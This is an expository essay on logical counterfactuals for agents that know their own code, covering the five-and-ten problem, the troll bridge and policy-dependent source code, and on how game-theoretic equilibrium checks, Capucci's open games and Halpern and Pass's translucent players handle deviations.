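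Demski and Garrabrant concede that this asymmetry makes their example slightly unfair. They consider a more even-handed agent, which accepts the first proof it finds that assigns a payoff to each action and then takes the action with the higher payoff. This agent's choice depends on the order in which it searches for proofs. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the obvious theorem has a very short proof.

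But spurious proofs can also be short. A proof of the obvious theorem has to establish what the universe returns, so it gets longer if someone rewrites U as an obscure program with the same behaviour. The spurious proof hardly gets longer, since it can bypass the complicated part. If U is obscure enough, the agent finds the spurious proof first, so its choice between the two banknotes depends on how hard U is to read, which it should not.

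### Uncertainty about the hardware

A common reply is that no real agent is certain which action it will take. It may know its source code, but it can't know that its hardware will run the code correctly. Every action then has positive probability, so conditioning on an action never produces 0/0.

Demski and Garrabrant answer that the spurious proof often still works. If an agent is 95% sure it faces a five-and-ten problem, the proof can go through within that 95%. They also doubt that the probabilities would be useful. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that almost always takes a worse action and takes the best one only if cosmic rays have hit its circuits. Conditional on taking the best action, the agent has been damaged and would pay a large sum to be reset.

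Suppose an agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill takes the $5 unless a cosmic ray strikes, which has a probability of one in a million, and that the reset after a strike costs $20. The expected payoff given that it takes the $5 is $5. Given that it takes the $10, a ray has certainly struck, so the expected payoff is 10 − 20 = −$10. The ray's probability cancels out, so making the ray rarer doesn't change either payoff. Soares and Fallenstein argue that the conditional distribution reflects what could cause the agent to take the action, which has no bearing on what the action would achieve. The agent avoids the $10 because only a damaged agent would take it, which is true only because the agent avoids it.

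*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds the required uncertainty into the agent's beliefs. It describes agents that predict their own actions as well as what they will observe. Each agent spreads its belief over "universes", which are hypotheses about itself and its surroundings together, and chooses by comparing what it expects to observe given each action. The agent must give every possible history a positive probability, a condition called a *grain of uncertainty*. Including one hypothesis under which everything happens at random is enough to meet this condition.

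A grain of uncertainty about the agent's own action is enough to define the conditionals, but it doesn't make them sensible. Suppose an agent is almost sure that it takes the $5 and that the universe pays out whatever it takes. It assigns the remaining probability to a random universe, where it is equally likely to take either bill and equally likely to receive $0, $5 or $10. Only the random universe allows it to take the $10, so its expected payoff given that it takes the $10 is the average of those three amounts, $5. Its expected payoff given that it takes the $5 is also $5. The agent therefore has no reason to switch, and while it keeps taking the $5, it never learns that the $10 is worth more. An agent with richer hypotheses, including some in which it takes the $10 and receives $10, would do better, but the grain of uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it has them.

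Meulemans and colleagues face the original difficulty again in the long run. If an agent's policy is deterministic and its predictions become exact, the probability of every action except the one the policy chooses falls to zero. Their solution, a *conditional completion*, uses the limits of the conditional probabilities from a sequence of models that all satisfy the grain of uncertainty and approach the exact one.

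The result depends on the series. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, suppose both twins cooperate with a probability that approaches 1. If the remaining probability goes to both defecting, then in the limit a twin who defects expects the other to defect, so defecting is worth 1 and cooperating is worth 2. The paper uses this example to justify cooperation. But if nearly all the remaining probability goes to one twin defecting alone, then in the limit that twin expects the other to cooperate even if she defects, so defecting is worth 3. Both series approach the same exact prediction, that both twins cooperate.

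Meulemans and colleagues want a solution that doesn't depend on each agent's private beliefs, so they take the missing conditionals from a probability distribution that someone outside the game provides and all the agents know. They defend this by pointing out that classical game theory also has to assume that the other players' policies stay the same. The comparison is fair, but in both cases the agent receives its counterfactuals from someone else.

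### Forced exploration

An agent could sometimes take the other action instead of imagining it. Under *epsilon-exploration*, the agent acts at random with a small probability, epsilon. If it meets the same problem often enough, it learns what each action does. An agent that usually takes the $5 but picks a bill at random in one round out of a hundred will take the $10 about five times in a thousand rounds. It receives 10 each time, so it can't keep believing that the $10 pays nothing.

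Demski and Garrabrant add the condition that the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. If it could, it might treat exploratory rounds as a separate case and learn nothing from them about ordinary ones. It might also be able to prove, before an ordinary round, that it would take the $5, which would make the spurious proof possible again. They suggest having the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do.

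This repair works only if the agent can try each action repeatedly, and some actions can be taken only once. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, a post from the same line of research, gives the example of a button that destroys the world. An agent that is forced to try everything will eventually press it. The post's preferred alternative is an agent that experiments only when it judges the information worth the risk, but the post doesn't prove that such an agent would learn enough.

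Even where exploration is safe and frequent, the agent can draw the wrong conclusion from it. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an epsilon-exploring agent applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer wants someone who wouldn't steal even if they could get away with it, and is either an excellent judge of character or able to read the applicant's source code. If the agent steals only as a rare random exploration, the interviewer may fail to foresee the theft, or may see no point in punishing a one-off. The agent gets the job and the stolen goods, so its records associate stealing with a good outcome. If it then made stealing its normal policy, the interviewer would detect this and reject the agent.

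The data accurately describe what happens when the agent steals unpredictably, but the agent needs to know what happens if it is an agent that steals. In the five-and-ten problem, the results are the same because the outcome depends only on which bill the agent takes. They differ when something in the environment responds to the agent's program, as a predictor or a copy of the agent does.

### Agents that can't foresee their own choice

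The most natural fix seems to be to drop the unrealistic assumption that an agent knows every logical truth. A limited agent may have its own source code and still not know what it will do until it has finished deciding. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) rely on this in *Understanding Trust* when they define the expected utility of an action given that the agent takes it. From outside, "the agent's policy selects a" is a contradiction for every action but one. They instead treat it as a sentence in the agent's own language, something like "I do a", which is neither contradictory nor trivially true if the agent doesn't yet know the details of its policy.

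This makes the conditional expectations well defined when the agent needs them, but they must also be accurate. One of the paper's theorems gives conditions under which an agent that chooses its actions one at a time would see no benefit in modifying itself. The proof assumes that if some whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent also expects that policy's individual actions to be at least as good as the ones it would take itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent's trust in itself then depends on assuming that it believes its own decisions are good.

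Levine describes a more detailed theory of limited reasoning, called *logical induction*. A logical inductor assigns prices between 0 and 1 to mathematical sentences as if they were stocks, and adjusts them as a slow process proves more theorems. No efficient trader with limited losses should be able to make unlimited profits from these prices. Before it has a proof either way, such a reasoner can be 60% confident that it will take the $10. But if it faces many similar choices, it can learn to predict itself, and it will again have very little basis for its estimates about the actions it hardly ever takes.

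The agent that took the $5 wasn't logically omniscient. It searched for proofs for a limited time, and one that it found led it to the wrong choice. Demski and Garrabrant think that a logically omniscient agent can't avoid this problem, and that dropping the assumption of omniscience doesn't remove it.

### The troll bridge

The *chicken rule* is a more direct way to stop an agent from proving what it will do. Under this rule, an agent immediately takes an action if it assigns that action probability zero. An agent with consistent beliefs therefore never rules out an option, so the usual spurious proofs fail and every conditional expectation is defined. The *troll bridge problem* tests agents that follow this rule.

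An agent can cross a bridge or stay. Staying pays 0 and crossing safely pays 10. A troll under the bridge blows it up, giving the agent −10, if and only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule, which would mean its reasoning had gone wrong. When the rule doesn't apply, the agent takes the action with the higher expected payoff and stays if there is a tie. Its probabilities respect logic, so it gives probability 1 to whatever it proves. It seems the agent could cross because crossing pays more, and the troll would leave it alone.

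Let Q be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". The agent can reason as follows. Suppose Q is provable and the agent crosses. Crossing can't have had the higher expected payoff, because Q is provable and staying pays 0. So the agent must have crossed because of the chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge. Therefore, if Q is provable, Q is true. By Löb's theorem, Q is provable. The agent concludes that crossing pays −10, so it stays.

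The size of the danger makes no difference to the agent, which would give up 10 units to avoid an explosion that lost it only a millionth of a unit. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* identifies this insensitivity to risk as the fault. Staying would be understandable caution if the agent thought its logic was probably inconsistent, but it stays whatever probability it initially gave to inconsistency. The post contrasts it with a simple learning agent that does no logical reasoning and faces a troll that punishes exploration. That agent may also fail to cross, but if it starts out optimistic, it crosses, is rewarded and keeps crossing.

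Letting the agent's beliefs follow logic a little less strictly can block the proof. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* considers this unprincipled, because an agent generally gains by bringing its beliefs closer to what it can prove, and it has no independent reason to stop just short of the point where the proof works.

Another response is to separate counterfactuals from conditionals. The post writes C(A|B) for "if B were the case, A would be", and its minimal theory requires only that A is true whenever C(A|B) and B are both true. An agent can then prove that crossing leads to −10 and still hold that it would get 10 if it crossed. "Q is provable" therefore no longer implies "the agent doesn't cross for the payoff", so Löb's theorem no longer applies.

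However, according to the post, an agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones is open to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that it would accept one by one and that together guarantee a loss. The author would prefer an agent to compute the two kinds of expectation separately, with both agreeing in every situation that really arises but able to differ inside a hypothetical argument. At the troll bridge, both would be 10 for crossing. Under the supposition that Q is provable, only the conditional one would drop to −10. The agent would still cross under that supposition, so the troll argument would fail and the supposition would never come true. The author admits to not having constructed such a theory.

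### What an adequate account would have to supply

An agent needs a value for each available action, including any it can prove it won't take. These values also shouldn't depend on irrelevant details. For example, the value of taking the $10 shouldn't depend on how obscurely the universe program is written, the order in which the agent searches for proofs, or the choice of default.

The requirement that C(A|B) and B together imply A is sensible but too weak. An agent that believes it would get nothing by taking the $10 could refute that belief by taking the $10, but if it always takes the $5, it never tests the belief. So the account also needs to explain how counterfactual beliefs come to match the real consequences of actions without the agent having to try every disastrous option. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* calls for a theory of learning for this reason.

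It is less clear that there is a single correct set of counterfactuals to learn. The post compares counterfactuals to probability theory, whose founders didn't have to decide which beliefs were correct before finding rules that every reasonable set of beliefs must obey. Counterfactuals might likewise be subjective within limits. Demski and Garrabrant anticipate this view and argue that calling counterfactuals subjective doesn't solve the puzzle, because intelligent agents do something when they make decisions, and we would still like to know what it is. They grant that correct answers are easy to write down from outside the problem, but the agent can't observe how its world depends on the agent itself.

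People choose easily between the $5 and the $10, even when their counterfactuals are strange. Someone who knows she will take the $10 might say that she would have to be blind to take the $5. This absurd prediction does no harm because it counts against the worse option, whereas the formal agent makes an equally absurd prediction about the better one. An account of human choice would have to explain why people's absurd predictions so rarely count against the better option, and Demski and Garrabrant don't know of one that does.

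An account could meet all these demands for the two banknotes and still not solve the twins' problem, where the agent also has to know what its copy would do. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent should treat an exact copy as fully under its control, and that its control over similar agents should fall sharply as their logical correlation with it weakens. They have no rule for how fast control should fall or how to measure the correlation.

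## The view that an equilibrium check needs no logical counterfactuals

The five-and-ten agent goes wrong while evaluating its own options. When a game theorist checks an equilibrium, she evaluates the options herself, and the players don't have to. On one view, this removes the apparent conflict between the two subjects, because the payoff from a deviation is a fact about the game whether or not any player could reason about it.

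### The check as the modeller's calculation

If each player's move is acceptable in the context that player faces, and this context holds the other players' moves fixed, then the profile is an equilibrium. Neither condition involves anyone's beliefs, so the players could be people, bacteria or short programs.

Why the moves are acceptable is a separate question. An economist might say that the players are rational and know the rules and one another's beliefs. An evolutionary biologist might say that natural selection removed the strategies that did worse. An engineer who trained the players would cite their training by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a program's parameters to improve its score.

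John Nash himself offered an explanation of this sort, the "mass-action" interpretation, which *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* quotes. In it, participants come from large populations that play the game repeatedly, and they favour the strategies they see doing well. They need neither full knowledge of the game nor a talent for complex reasoning. Someone else in the population has already played B and received its payoff, so that payoff isn't hypothetical.

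When two players do reason about each other, their conjectures, meaning the probabilities each assigns to the other's moves, form a Nash equilibrium if each knows both payoff functions, the other's rationality and the other's conjecture. Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger showed this in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*. The result does not require common knowledge, in which everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), common knowledge of rationality is neither necessary nor sufficient for equilibrium play. The entry also reports a common complaint about such results, that it is unclear how players who choose at the same time could come to know so much about each other's choices.

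On the modeller's view, a deterministic player poses no special problem. A program that returns A cannot return B, but the modeller computes q(σ[i ↦ B]) without supposing that the program returns B. She only looks up the payoff of a combination of moves, which involves no contradiction.

### Who cuts the hole

The context (x, k) of an open game describes a player's surroundings with a gap where the move goes, so it is a version of the "hole for the agent" that Demski and Garrabrant describe. The hole is easy to make in the five-and-ten problem, where the universe program U calls the agent's program and returns the result. If we replace the call with a variable a, U becomes a function with U(5) = 5 and U(10) = 10. Argmax applied to this function gives 10, without our having to prove anything about the agent.

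The twin prisoner's dilemma is harder. The universe calls the same program twice, once for each player, and assigns payoffs from the table. Suppose the program defects. If we replace only the first call with a variable, the first player's payoff is 0 if the variable is C and 1 if it is D. If we replace both calls, the payoff is 2 for C and 1 for D. The code doesn't determine which edit is right. And if the second twin runs an equivalent program written in another language, or a predictor reaches the same answer by a shortcut, the universe may not contain a second call to replace.

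This is why Demski and Garrabrant think cutting the hole is most of the problem. They reply to the modeller that real agents have to decide from inside the world, and somehow do. They say they study agents that know their own actions because such agents expose a confusion about what the consequences of an action are, not because they worry that future machines will get stuck on deductions about their own behaviour. The confusion arises even when the agent knows everything about its world and only has to pick the larger sum of money.

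I see no contradiction between the two positions, which answer different questions.

The modeller does not need logical counterfactuals because she, or whoever wrote down the game, has already specified which parts of the world vary with the move. An agent inside the world has to determine this for itself.

### Moving the comparison into the game

Some researchers who work on open games also dislike leaving the comparison to the modeller. The backward wires in these models already seem related to the players' thinking. *A compositional game to fairly divide homogeneous cake* (2023), for example, models a series of players who each choose between two pieces of cake and then cut two new pieces for the next player. According to the paper, no information really travels backwards in such a game, and the backward direction reflects the players' reasoning about what later players will choose.

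Capucci (2023), in *Diegetic Representation of Feedback in Open Games*, objects that most of this reasoning still happens outside the game, and complains that "open games with agency" contain no agents. He borrows the term *diegetic* from the study of narrative, where it describes things within the world of the story, such as a film's dialogue but not its soundtrack. In the version of open games he criticises, the modeller supplies a starting state and a payoff function, then applies a selection function to the finished whole. The moves and payments are part of the game, but the comparison of strategies is extra-diegetic.

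His remedy is to change what the game passes back. Let V be the set of payoffs, usually a list with one number for each player. A stage of the game has a play function from Ω × X to Y, where Ω contains the strategies, X the states before the move and Y the states after it. In an ordinary open game, the stage receives a single value from whatever comes later. In Capucci's, it receives a whole function u : Y → V. If ω̄ is the current strategy and x̄ the current state, the stage then sends out two functions:

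u_Ω(ω) = u(play(ω, x̄)), which goes to the player who moves at this stage

u_X(x) = u(play(ω̄, x)), which goes to the stage before

The first varies the player's strategy and keeps the state fixed. The second does the reverse, so the function that reaches an earlier player already has the later players' strategies built into it.

One component does the work of holding the others fixed. Capucci calls it the *Nashator*:

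(x̄, ȳ, u) ↦ (u(−, ȳ), u(x̄, −))

The dash marks the free argument. The Nashator takes a payoff function of two choices and the current choices, and returns two functions of one choice each. At (C, C) in the prisoner's dilemma, the row player receives the function that sends C to (2, 2) and D to (3, 0), and the column player receives the one that sends C to (2, 2) and D to (0, 3). Without the Nashator, the pair would receive the entire payoff table and could evaluate a joint switch, as a coalition would. Capucci observes that there is a standard way to break up a coalition but none to form one, because its members would first have to agree on how to share the payoffs. He also admits that letting every player see everyone's payoffs is a simplification.

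The game now includes each player's selection function, which takes the player's current strategy and payoff function and returns a set of strategies to change to. Once the modeller supplies the starting state and the payoffs, the whole game becomes a function G that maps each profile to a set of profiles. Capucci proves that, for players who maximise, a profile ω̄ is a Nash equilibrium exactly when it is a *fixed point* of G, meaning that ω̄ belongs to G(ω̄).

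G carries the same information as the older best-response relation, so the theorem yields no new equilibria. It also doesn't show that players who keep responding to their feedback will reach one. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match while the second wins if they differ. If both start with heads, repeated best responses lead from heads-heads to heads-tails, tails-tails, tails-heads, and back to heads-heads. G has no fixed point in this game. Capucci leaves a theory of such paths to later work.

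He prefers a variant in which the feedback is the difference u(z) − u(z̄), where z̄ is the actual outcome and z an alternative. Game theorists call this *regret*. At (C, C), the row player's feedback would be 0 for C and 1 for D. A maximiser would make the same choice as before, since subtracting a constant doesn't change which option is best.

Capucci's player receives its current strategy alongside a payoff for every strategy, so being certain of its current strategy doesn't affect the payoffs. The five-and-ten agent had no such protection. The player is still not an embedded agent, because the structure of the game supplies the payoff function. The player doesn't derive that function from facts about a world that includes its own program, as Emmy would have to, and nothing in the construction represents the program that produced ω̄ or another player's knowledge of that program. The player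 resembles Alexei, with his reasoning included in the model.

### Trying the alternatives

Capucci compares his feedback with backpropagation, which engineers use to train neural networks. There, too, the signal that travels back concerns alternatives, since it describes how the error would change if the parameters moved slightly in any direction. The training doesn't use the value of the error at the current setting. A learner gets this information only for small changes, whereas Capucci's players get it for every strategy they have.

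The software built on open games has moved in the same direction. The Open Game Engine, a Haskell library, was designed to check equilibria. CyberCat Institute's *From Equilibrium Checking to Learning with the Open Game Engine* describes how the engine's developers adapted it to learning. The idea goes back to 2019, when the post's author used the engine to reproduce a model from environmental economics. In the theory, an open game takes a strategy profile and returns true if it is an equilibrium and false otherwise. In practice, the engine returned a fuller record for each decision, including the move played, the best available move and the payoff from each. For learning, the developers replaced this output with a single number, the payoff, and attached an optimiser outside the game that repeatedly adjusts the strategy to raise the payoff and reruns the game.

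They used this in a pilot project with a major airline on setting ticket prices in response to competitors. A strategy there is a rule for how a price changes over time. In one mode, the modeller fixes one competitor's strategy and the other learns the best reply, which amounts to a search through unilateral deviations. CyberCat Institute reports very strong guarantees that this search will converge. In the other mode, both competitors learn at once. This mode has few guarantees, although in the developers' experience it usually works very well.

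The learner needs no theory of what an impossible action would have led to, because it finds out what another price would earn by running the model with that price. Each run has its own parameters, and the strategy never deviates within a run. The example is limited, though, because the trials take place in a model of the market, and the modeller has again chosen in advance where a different strategy can be substituted. When both competitors learn together, the payoff one recorded for a strategy may also be out of date, because its rival has since changed. As with forced exploration, occasionally trying an action can have different results from regularly taking it.

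### Players who reason about moves that nobody makes

Game theorists cannot always leave the reasoning to selection or training. *Epistemic game theory* studies what players know and believe, and it relies heavily on counterfactuals. Stalnaker (1996) points out in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* that deliberation involves thinking about situations that the agent knows will never happen. He argues that the branches of a game tree and the cells of a payoff table already represent these possibilities, but that game theorists have left much of the reasoning about them to informal commentary.

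In the standard models in this field, players have made their decisions and know what they are. They can still compare strategies, because the rules of the game assign an outcome to each one. The difficulty is determining what the other players should then believe about someone who makes a move she was certain not to make.

A game discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how much the answer matters. Ann can stop or continue. If she continues, Bob can stop or continue, and if he continues, Ann chooses once more. Both players receive the same payoff: 2 if Ann stops on her first turn, 1 if Bob stops, 0 if Ann stops on her second turn, and 3 if nobody stops. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, both players always continue.

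Suppose that Ann stops at once, that Bob would stop if he got a turn, and that Ann would continue at her last chance. Both know all this. Ann's choice is reasonable, since continuing would get her 1 instead of 2. Whether Bob's plan is rational depends on what he would believe if his turn came.

On Stalnaker's approach, Ann's unexpected move could change Bob's beliefs about her. He might come to think that she could stop at the end and leave him with 0, in which case it is not irrational for him to stop and take 1. Stalnaker represents such changes with a selection function, which is different from the function of the same name in compositional game theory. His function takes a state of the world and a point in the game, and returns the state that would hold if play reached that point. Strategies from that point on stay the same, but beliefs may change. Under this rule, Ann and Bob can have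 common knowledge that both are rational and still end up with 2 each.

Aumann judges Bob's plan by what Bob actually knows, including that his turn will never come. Bob knows that Ann would continue at the end, so he would get 3 by continuing, and his plan to stop is irrational. In 1995, Aumann proved that common knowledge of rationality in this sense leads to the subgame-perfect equilibrium. He called the claims about unreached points "substantive conditionals" and held that they are neither material conditionals nor counterfactuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the disagreement to the order of two quantifiers. Aumann requires one state of knowledge that makes every choice rational, whether or not play reaches it, while Stalnaker requires only that each choice be rational in some state of knowledge, which may differ between choices.

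The payoffs and strategies of this game are the same for both men. They disagree because a game tree specifies what would happen after an unexpected move but not what anyone would conclude from it. Checking for a Nash equilibrium doesn't depend on that conclusion, so it doesn't require settling the dispute.

Bonanno, in *Rational play in games*, tries to avoid the counterfactuals. He describes only what the players actually do, and he gives a player beliefs only at points that play reaches, before the player chooses. A player who hasn't yet chosen can consider each option without supposing anything false. This works for players whose choice is still open, but an agent that can deduce its choice from its own code may never be in that position.

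### Changing the code along with the action

Suppose a robot reads its own source code, A, takes action X, and later confirms by simulation that A always returns X in that situation. It remembers believing that it could have taken Y. There are two ways for such an agent to give up logical counterfactuals and still deliberate.

*Counterfactual nonrealism* is the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y. There are only the actions it takes and the observations it receives. Before acting, the robot doesn't know which action it will take, so it can consider what would follow from each and choose accordingly. These possibilities exist only relative to its ignorance, so they disappear once it has computed which action it will take.

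This makes it hard for one agent to assess another's choice. An observer with more computing power already knows that the robot will take X, so for that observer every material conditional that begins "if the robot takes Y" is true and uninformative. Even if the observer's extra knowledge makes it more right, it can't use these conditionals to compare X with Y. Nonrealism also has the problem of spurious proofs, since an agent that becomes sure of its action too early can make its own prediction come true. The chicken rule blocks those proofs but fails in the troll bridge problem.

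The second proposal is *policy-dependent source code*. A policy is a function from everything an agent might have observed to an action, and source code is one way of implementing a policy. The same code can't implement two policies, so if the robot had taken Y, it would have had different code, B, and would have read B when it looked. This supposition is false but not contradictory. The mistake was to imagine a different action while keeping the observation "my code is A".

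Accepting this view means accepting an unusual kind of dependence, in which what the robot reads about itself in the morning depends on what it would do in the afternoon. If its code had been B, its programmers would have written B, and something earlier would also have been different, perhaps a chance event or the initial state of the world. This is a backtracking counterfactual, and it doesn't specify which code B is.

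That gap can lead to bad decisions. Suppose an agent has faced the same choice many times, and the left path has always paid 10 and the right path 5. Its code sends it left. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine having code that goes right despite this history. Such code might be most likely in a very different world, where the right path pays 100. If the agent evaluates going right by the payoff in that world, it goes right and gets 5. Payoffs in the other world have no bearing on this choice, even if, as a defender can answer, it is stranger still to suppose that an optimiser's code picks the worse path. The same error arises in the example of the $1 bill, where supposing that the person took it would suggest that a stranger was paying $1,000 for it.

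A natural repair is to choose the B that differs from A only in returning Y in this one situation. There is then less reason to expect the rest of the world to change. But others could detect and punish this special case, as the troll does, and the repair doesn't determine whether they would.

With this repair, the proposal comes close to a unilateral deviation, in which the modeller also replaces the program with something else. But a unilateral deviation also requires that everyone else's strategies and beliefs remain the same in the closest situation where one player switches strategy, a condition that *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013) states explicitly. Under that condition, someone who had read the robot's code and predicted X would still predict X, even though she would have read B if the code had really been B.

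## Letting the other players' moves change with the deviation

A selection function tests a player's move using a function from her moves to outcomes. The standard way to construct that function is to hold everyone else's strategy fixed, but the definition of a selection function doesn't require this.

### The deviation map as a parameter

The selection test applies a deviation map and then the payoff rule q. The standard map replaces only player i's move in the profile σ:

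Uᵢ(σ)(α) = σ[i ↦ α]

We can replace Uᵢ with any other function Dᵢ that takes a profile and a move and returns a profile, and leave the rest of the equilibrium test alone. Each player can even have a different map. If the players are exact copies of one another, an obvious candidate is:

Dᵢ(σ)(α) = (α, ..., α)

In the prisoner's dilemma between copies, the standard map makes (D, D) the only equilibrium, as it does for any two maximisers. Under the replica map, the row player compares q(C, C), which is worth 2 to her, with q(D, D), which is worth 1. This map ignores σ, so she makes the same comparison at all four profiles, and argmax accepts only C. The column player's calculation is identical, so (C, C) is the only equilibrium. Both calculations use the same payoff table and maximising players.

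A causal decision theorist would use the standard map for the twins, because neither twin's move affects the other's. An evidential decision theorist would use the replica map, because a twin who learns that she cooperates also learns that her copy does. The two theorists can agree about the payoffs and about maximising, and disagree only about the map. This way of representing decision theories is a speculative extension of the theory of selection functions, and so far only a proof of concept.

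At profiles where the players' moves differ, the replica map assigns a player's current move the payoff from a different profile. At (C, D), for example, the row player gets 0, but the map values C at 2. This is harmless if the players really are copies, since (C, D) then can't occur, but the equilibrium test doesn't check whether they are. Suppose the row player uses the replica map and the column player uses the standard one. The row player accepts C at every profile and the column player accepts D at every profile, so (C, D) passes the test, even though the row player chose C because she values it at 2 and she receives 0.

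### Players who expect a switch to be noticed

In *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass let each player's beliefs determine what else would change if that player switched strategies. A player may believe that others would notice the switch and respond. In the paper's opening example, two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small gain r, and being sued costs a much larger amount p. Each firm has to discuss its plan with its board, so the plan may leak. Suppose a firm believes that a plan to sue would leak with probability ε, and that the other firm would sue only if it did. Then suing is worth r − εp and not suing is worth 0, so the firm doesn't sue if εp is greater than r. If p is 100 times r, any leak probability above 1% is enough to deter it.

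The formal model is a *counterfactual structure*. It contains a finite set of states, each with a strategy profile, and gives every player a probability distribution over states, representing her beliefs. It also contains a *closest-state function* f. The state f(ω, i, σ′ᵢ) is the one that would result if player i switched to σ′ᵢ in state ω, after any chain of reactions had settled. Player i must play σ′ᵢ in the new state, and if she was already playing it, the state must stay the same. The replica map violates the second condition at (C, D).

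Let μ be player i's beliefs, and let s₋ᵢ(ω) be the other players' strategies in state ω. Her strategy σᵢ is a best response if, for every alternative σ′ᵢ:

Σ μ(ω) uᵢ(σᵢ, s₋ᵢ(ω)) ≥ Σ μ(ω) uᵢ(σ′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ(f(ω, i, σ′ᵢ)))

Both sums run over all states. The left side is her expected payoff from what she is doing. For the right side, she takes each state she considers possible and replaces it with the closest state in which she plays σ′ᵢ, keeping the original state's probability. If f never changes the others' strategies, this is the ordinary definition of a best response.

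Each player in this model is certain of her own strategy, so probabilities conditional on her playing any other strategy are undefined. The inequality doesn't use them, because f supplies the states to consider. She judges the switch with her present beliefs. In Halpern and Pass's example, a cautious player considering a reckless strategy estimates its results in a cautious frame of mind, although she might estimate them differently in the frame of mind in which she would actually play it.

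Their main result concerns *common counterfactual belief of rationality*. This holds when everyone is rational, everyone believes that the others are rational and would remain so even if she switched strategies, everyone believes in the same way that the others believe this, and so on. A player doesn't have to believe that her own switch would be rational. Which strategies are compatible with this condition depends on f:

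- If the others' strategies and beliefs always stay the same, the compatible strategies are exactly the *rationalizable* ones. These are best responses to some belief about opponents who also play rationalizable strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, only D qualifies.
- If f can be anything, the compatible strategies are exactly those that survive repeated deletion of *minimax dominated* strategies. A strategy is minimax dominated if some other strategy's worst payoff is higher than its best payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, C pays 2 at best and D pays 1 at worst, so both survive.

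The second result is permissive because a player's beliefs about what the others will do if she switches can be arbitrarily pessimistic. We can justify any strategy that is not minimax dominated by supposing she expects the others to make the moves that are best for her if she keeps to it and worst for her if she switches.

The second condition still rules out some strategies. In one of the paper's examples, two players each name a whole number from 1 to k. Both receive the smaller number, and whoever named the larger one gets an extra 0.5. If k is 3, naming 1 gives at most 1, while any other choice gives at least 1.5, so both players rule out 1. With 1 ruled out, naming 2 gives at most 2, and naming 3 gives at least 2.5. Only (3, 3) remains, whatever the players believe about each other's reactions.

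A single probability can describe a simple case between the standard map and the replica map. Suppose the row player intends to cooperate and expects the column player to cooperate. She also believes there is a probability α that the column player would detect a switch to D and answer with D. Cooperating gives her 2, and defecting gives her an expected 3(1 − α) + α, or 3 − 2α. Cooperation is therefore a best response when α is at least ½.

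| Deviation map at (C, C) | What the other player does if she plays D | Her payoff from C, D | She accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (α = 0) | C | 2, 3 | D |
| α = ¼ | C with probability ¾, D with probability ¼ | 2, 2.5 | D |
| α = ½ | C or D with equal probability | 2, 2 | C and D |
| Replica (the same as α = 1 here) | D | 2, 1 | C |

The replica map and certain detection agree at (C, C) but differ at (D, D). A replica who considers switching from D to C expects the other replica to switch too, so she switches. A translucent player may expect the other to keep defecting, and then she stays with D. In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2014) define a *translucent equilibrium*, in which players are also right about what the others are doing. They show that every Nash equilibrium is a translucent equilibrium, so (D, D) qualifies. (C, C) also qualifies, but (C, D) does not, because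 a cooperator who is sure of facing a defector gets 0 and would get at least 1 by defecting, however the other player reacted.

### The evidence from human players

People often cooperate in one-shot games where the standard theory predicts that they won't. Capraro and Halpern (2016) propose that this is partly because they feel translucent. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a larger benefit b. Let β be the probability she gives to the other player cooperating if she does not deviate. She expects βb − c from cooperating and (1 − α)βb from defecting, so cooperation is a best response when:

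αβb ≥ c

With b = 2 and c = 1, adding 1 to every payoff gives the table used for the twins. When β = 1, the threshold for α is again ½. It rises to 0.625 for a player who is only 80% confident that the other will cooperate.

Their test does not use a new experiment. They collect six patterns from published experiments on four games and check whether the model reproduces them:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rises with the benefit and falls with the cost.
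- In the traveler's dilemma, two people claim compensation for identical damaged suitcases, and the lower claimant gets a bonus at the other's expense. Cooperation means claiming the maximum, and it falls as the bonus grows.
- In the public goods game, players pay into a common pool, and each dollar paid in returns a fixed fraction of a dollar to every player. Cooperation rises with that fraction and with the number of players.
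- In price competition, the firm with the lowest price makes all the sales. Cooperation means charging the maximum, and it falls with the number of firms and with the lowest price allowed.

The model reproduces all six if the population includes players with a wide range of values for α and β. The most interesting are the opposite effects of group size. In the public goods game, a larger group favors cooperation because more people might notice a defection and stop contributing. With N players and a return of ρ per dollar, cooperation is a best response when αβρ(N − 1) ≥ 1 − ρ, which requires at least five players if ρ is 0.5 and αβ is 0.25. In price competition, a larger group makes cooperation harder because a firm that charges the maximum sells nothing unless all its rivals do the same. If the lowest price allowed is half the maximum and each rival cooperates with probability 0.9, cooperation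 can't be rational with eight or more firms.

However, these patterns don't show that translucency is the cause. Capraro and Halpern report that a model by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, in which people care about total welfare and the worst-off person, also predicts all six. The two models differ in a game where one person decides who gains a sum of money and who loses the same sum. About one person in six strictly prefers to take the loss. The Charness–Rabin model can't explain this, while a translucent player might do it to win her social group's approval. But this explanation adds the group's approval to her payoffs, so it isn't evidence that she expects another player's move to change with hers.

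An experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky is a better test of that belief. According to *Balanced Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks*, participants saw the payoffs and played a series of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, each against a different opponent. They learned the opponent's move before choosing in some games but not in others. Capraro and Halpern report that about 90% defected when they knew the move and 63% when they did not. Translucency predicts a difference in this direction, because a player can't expect to change a move she already knows.

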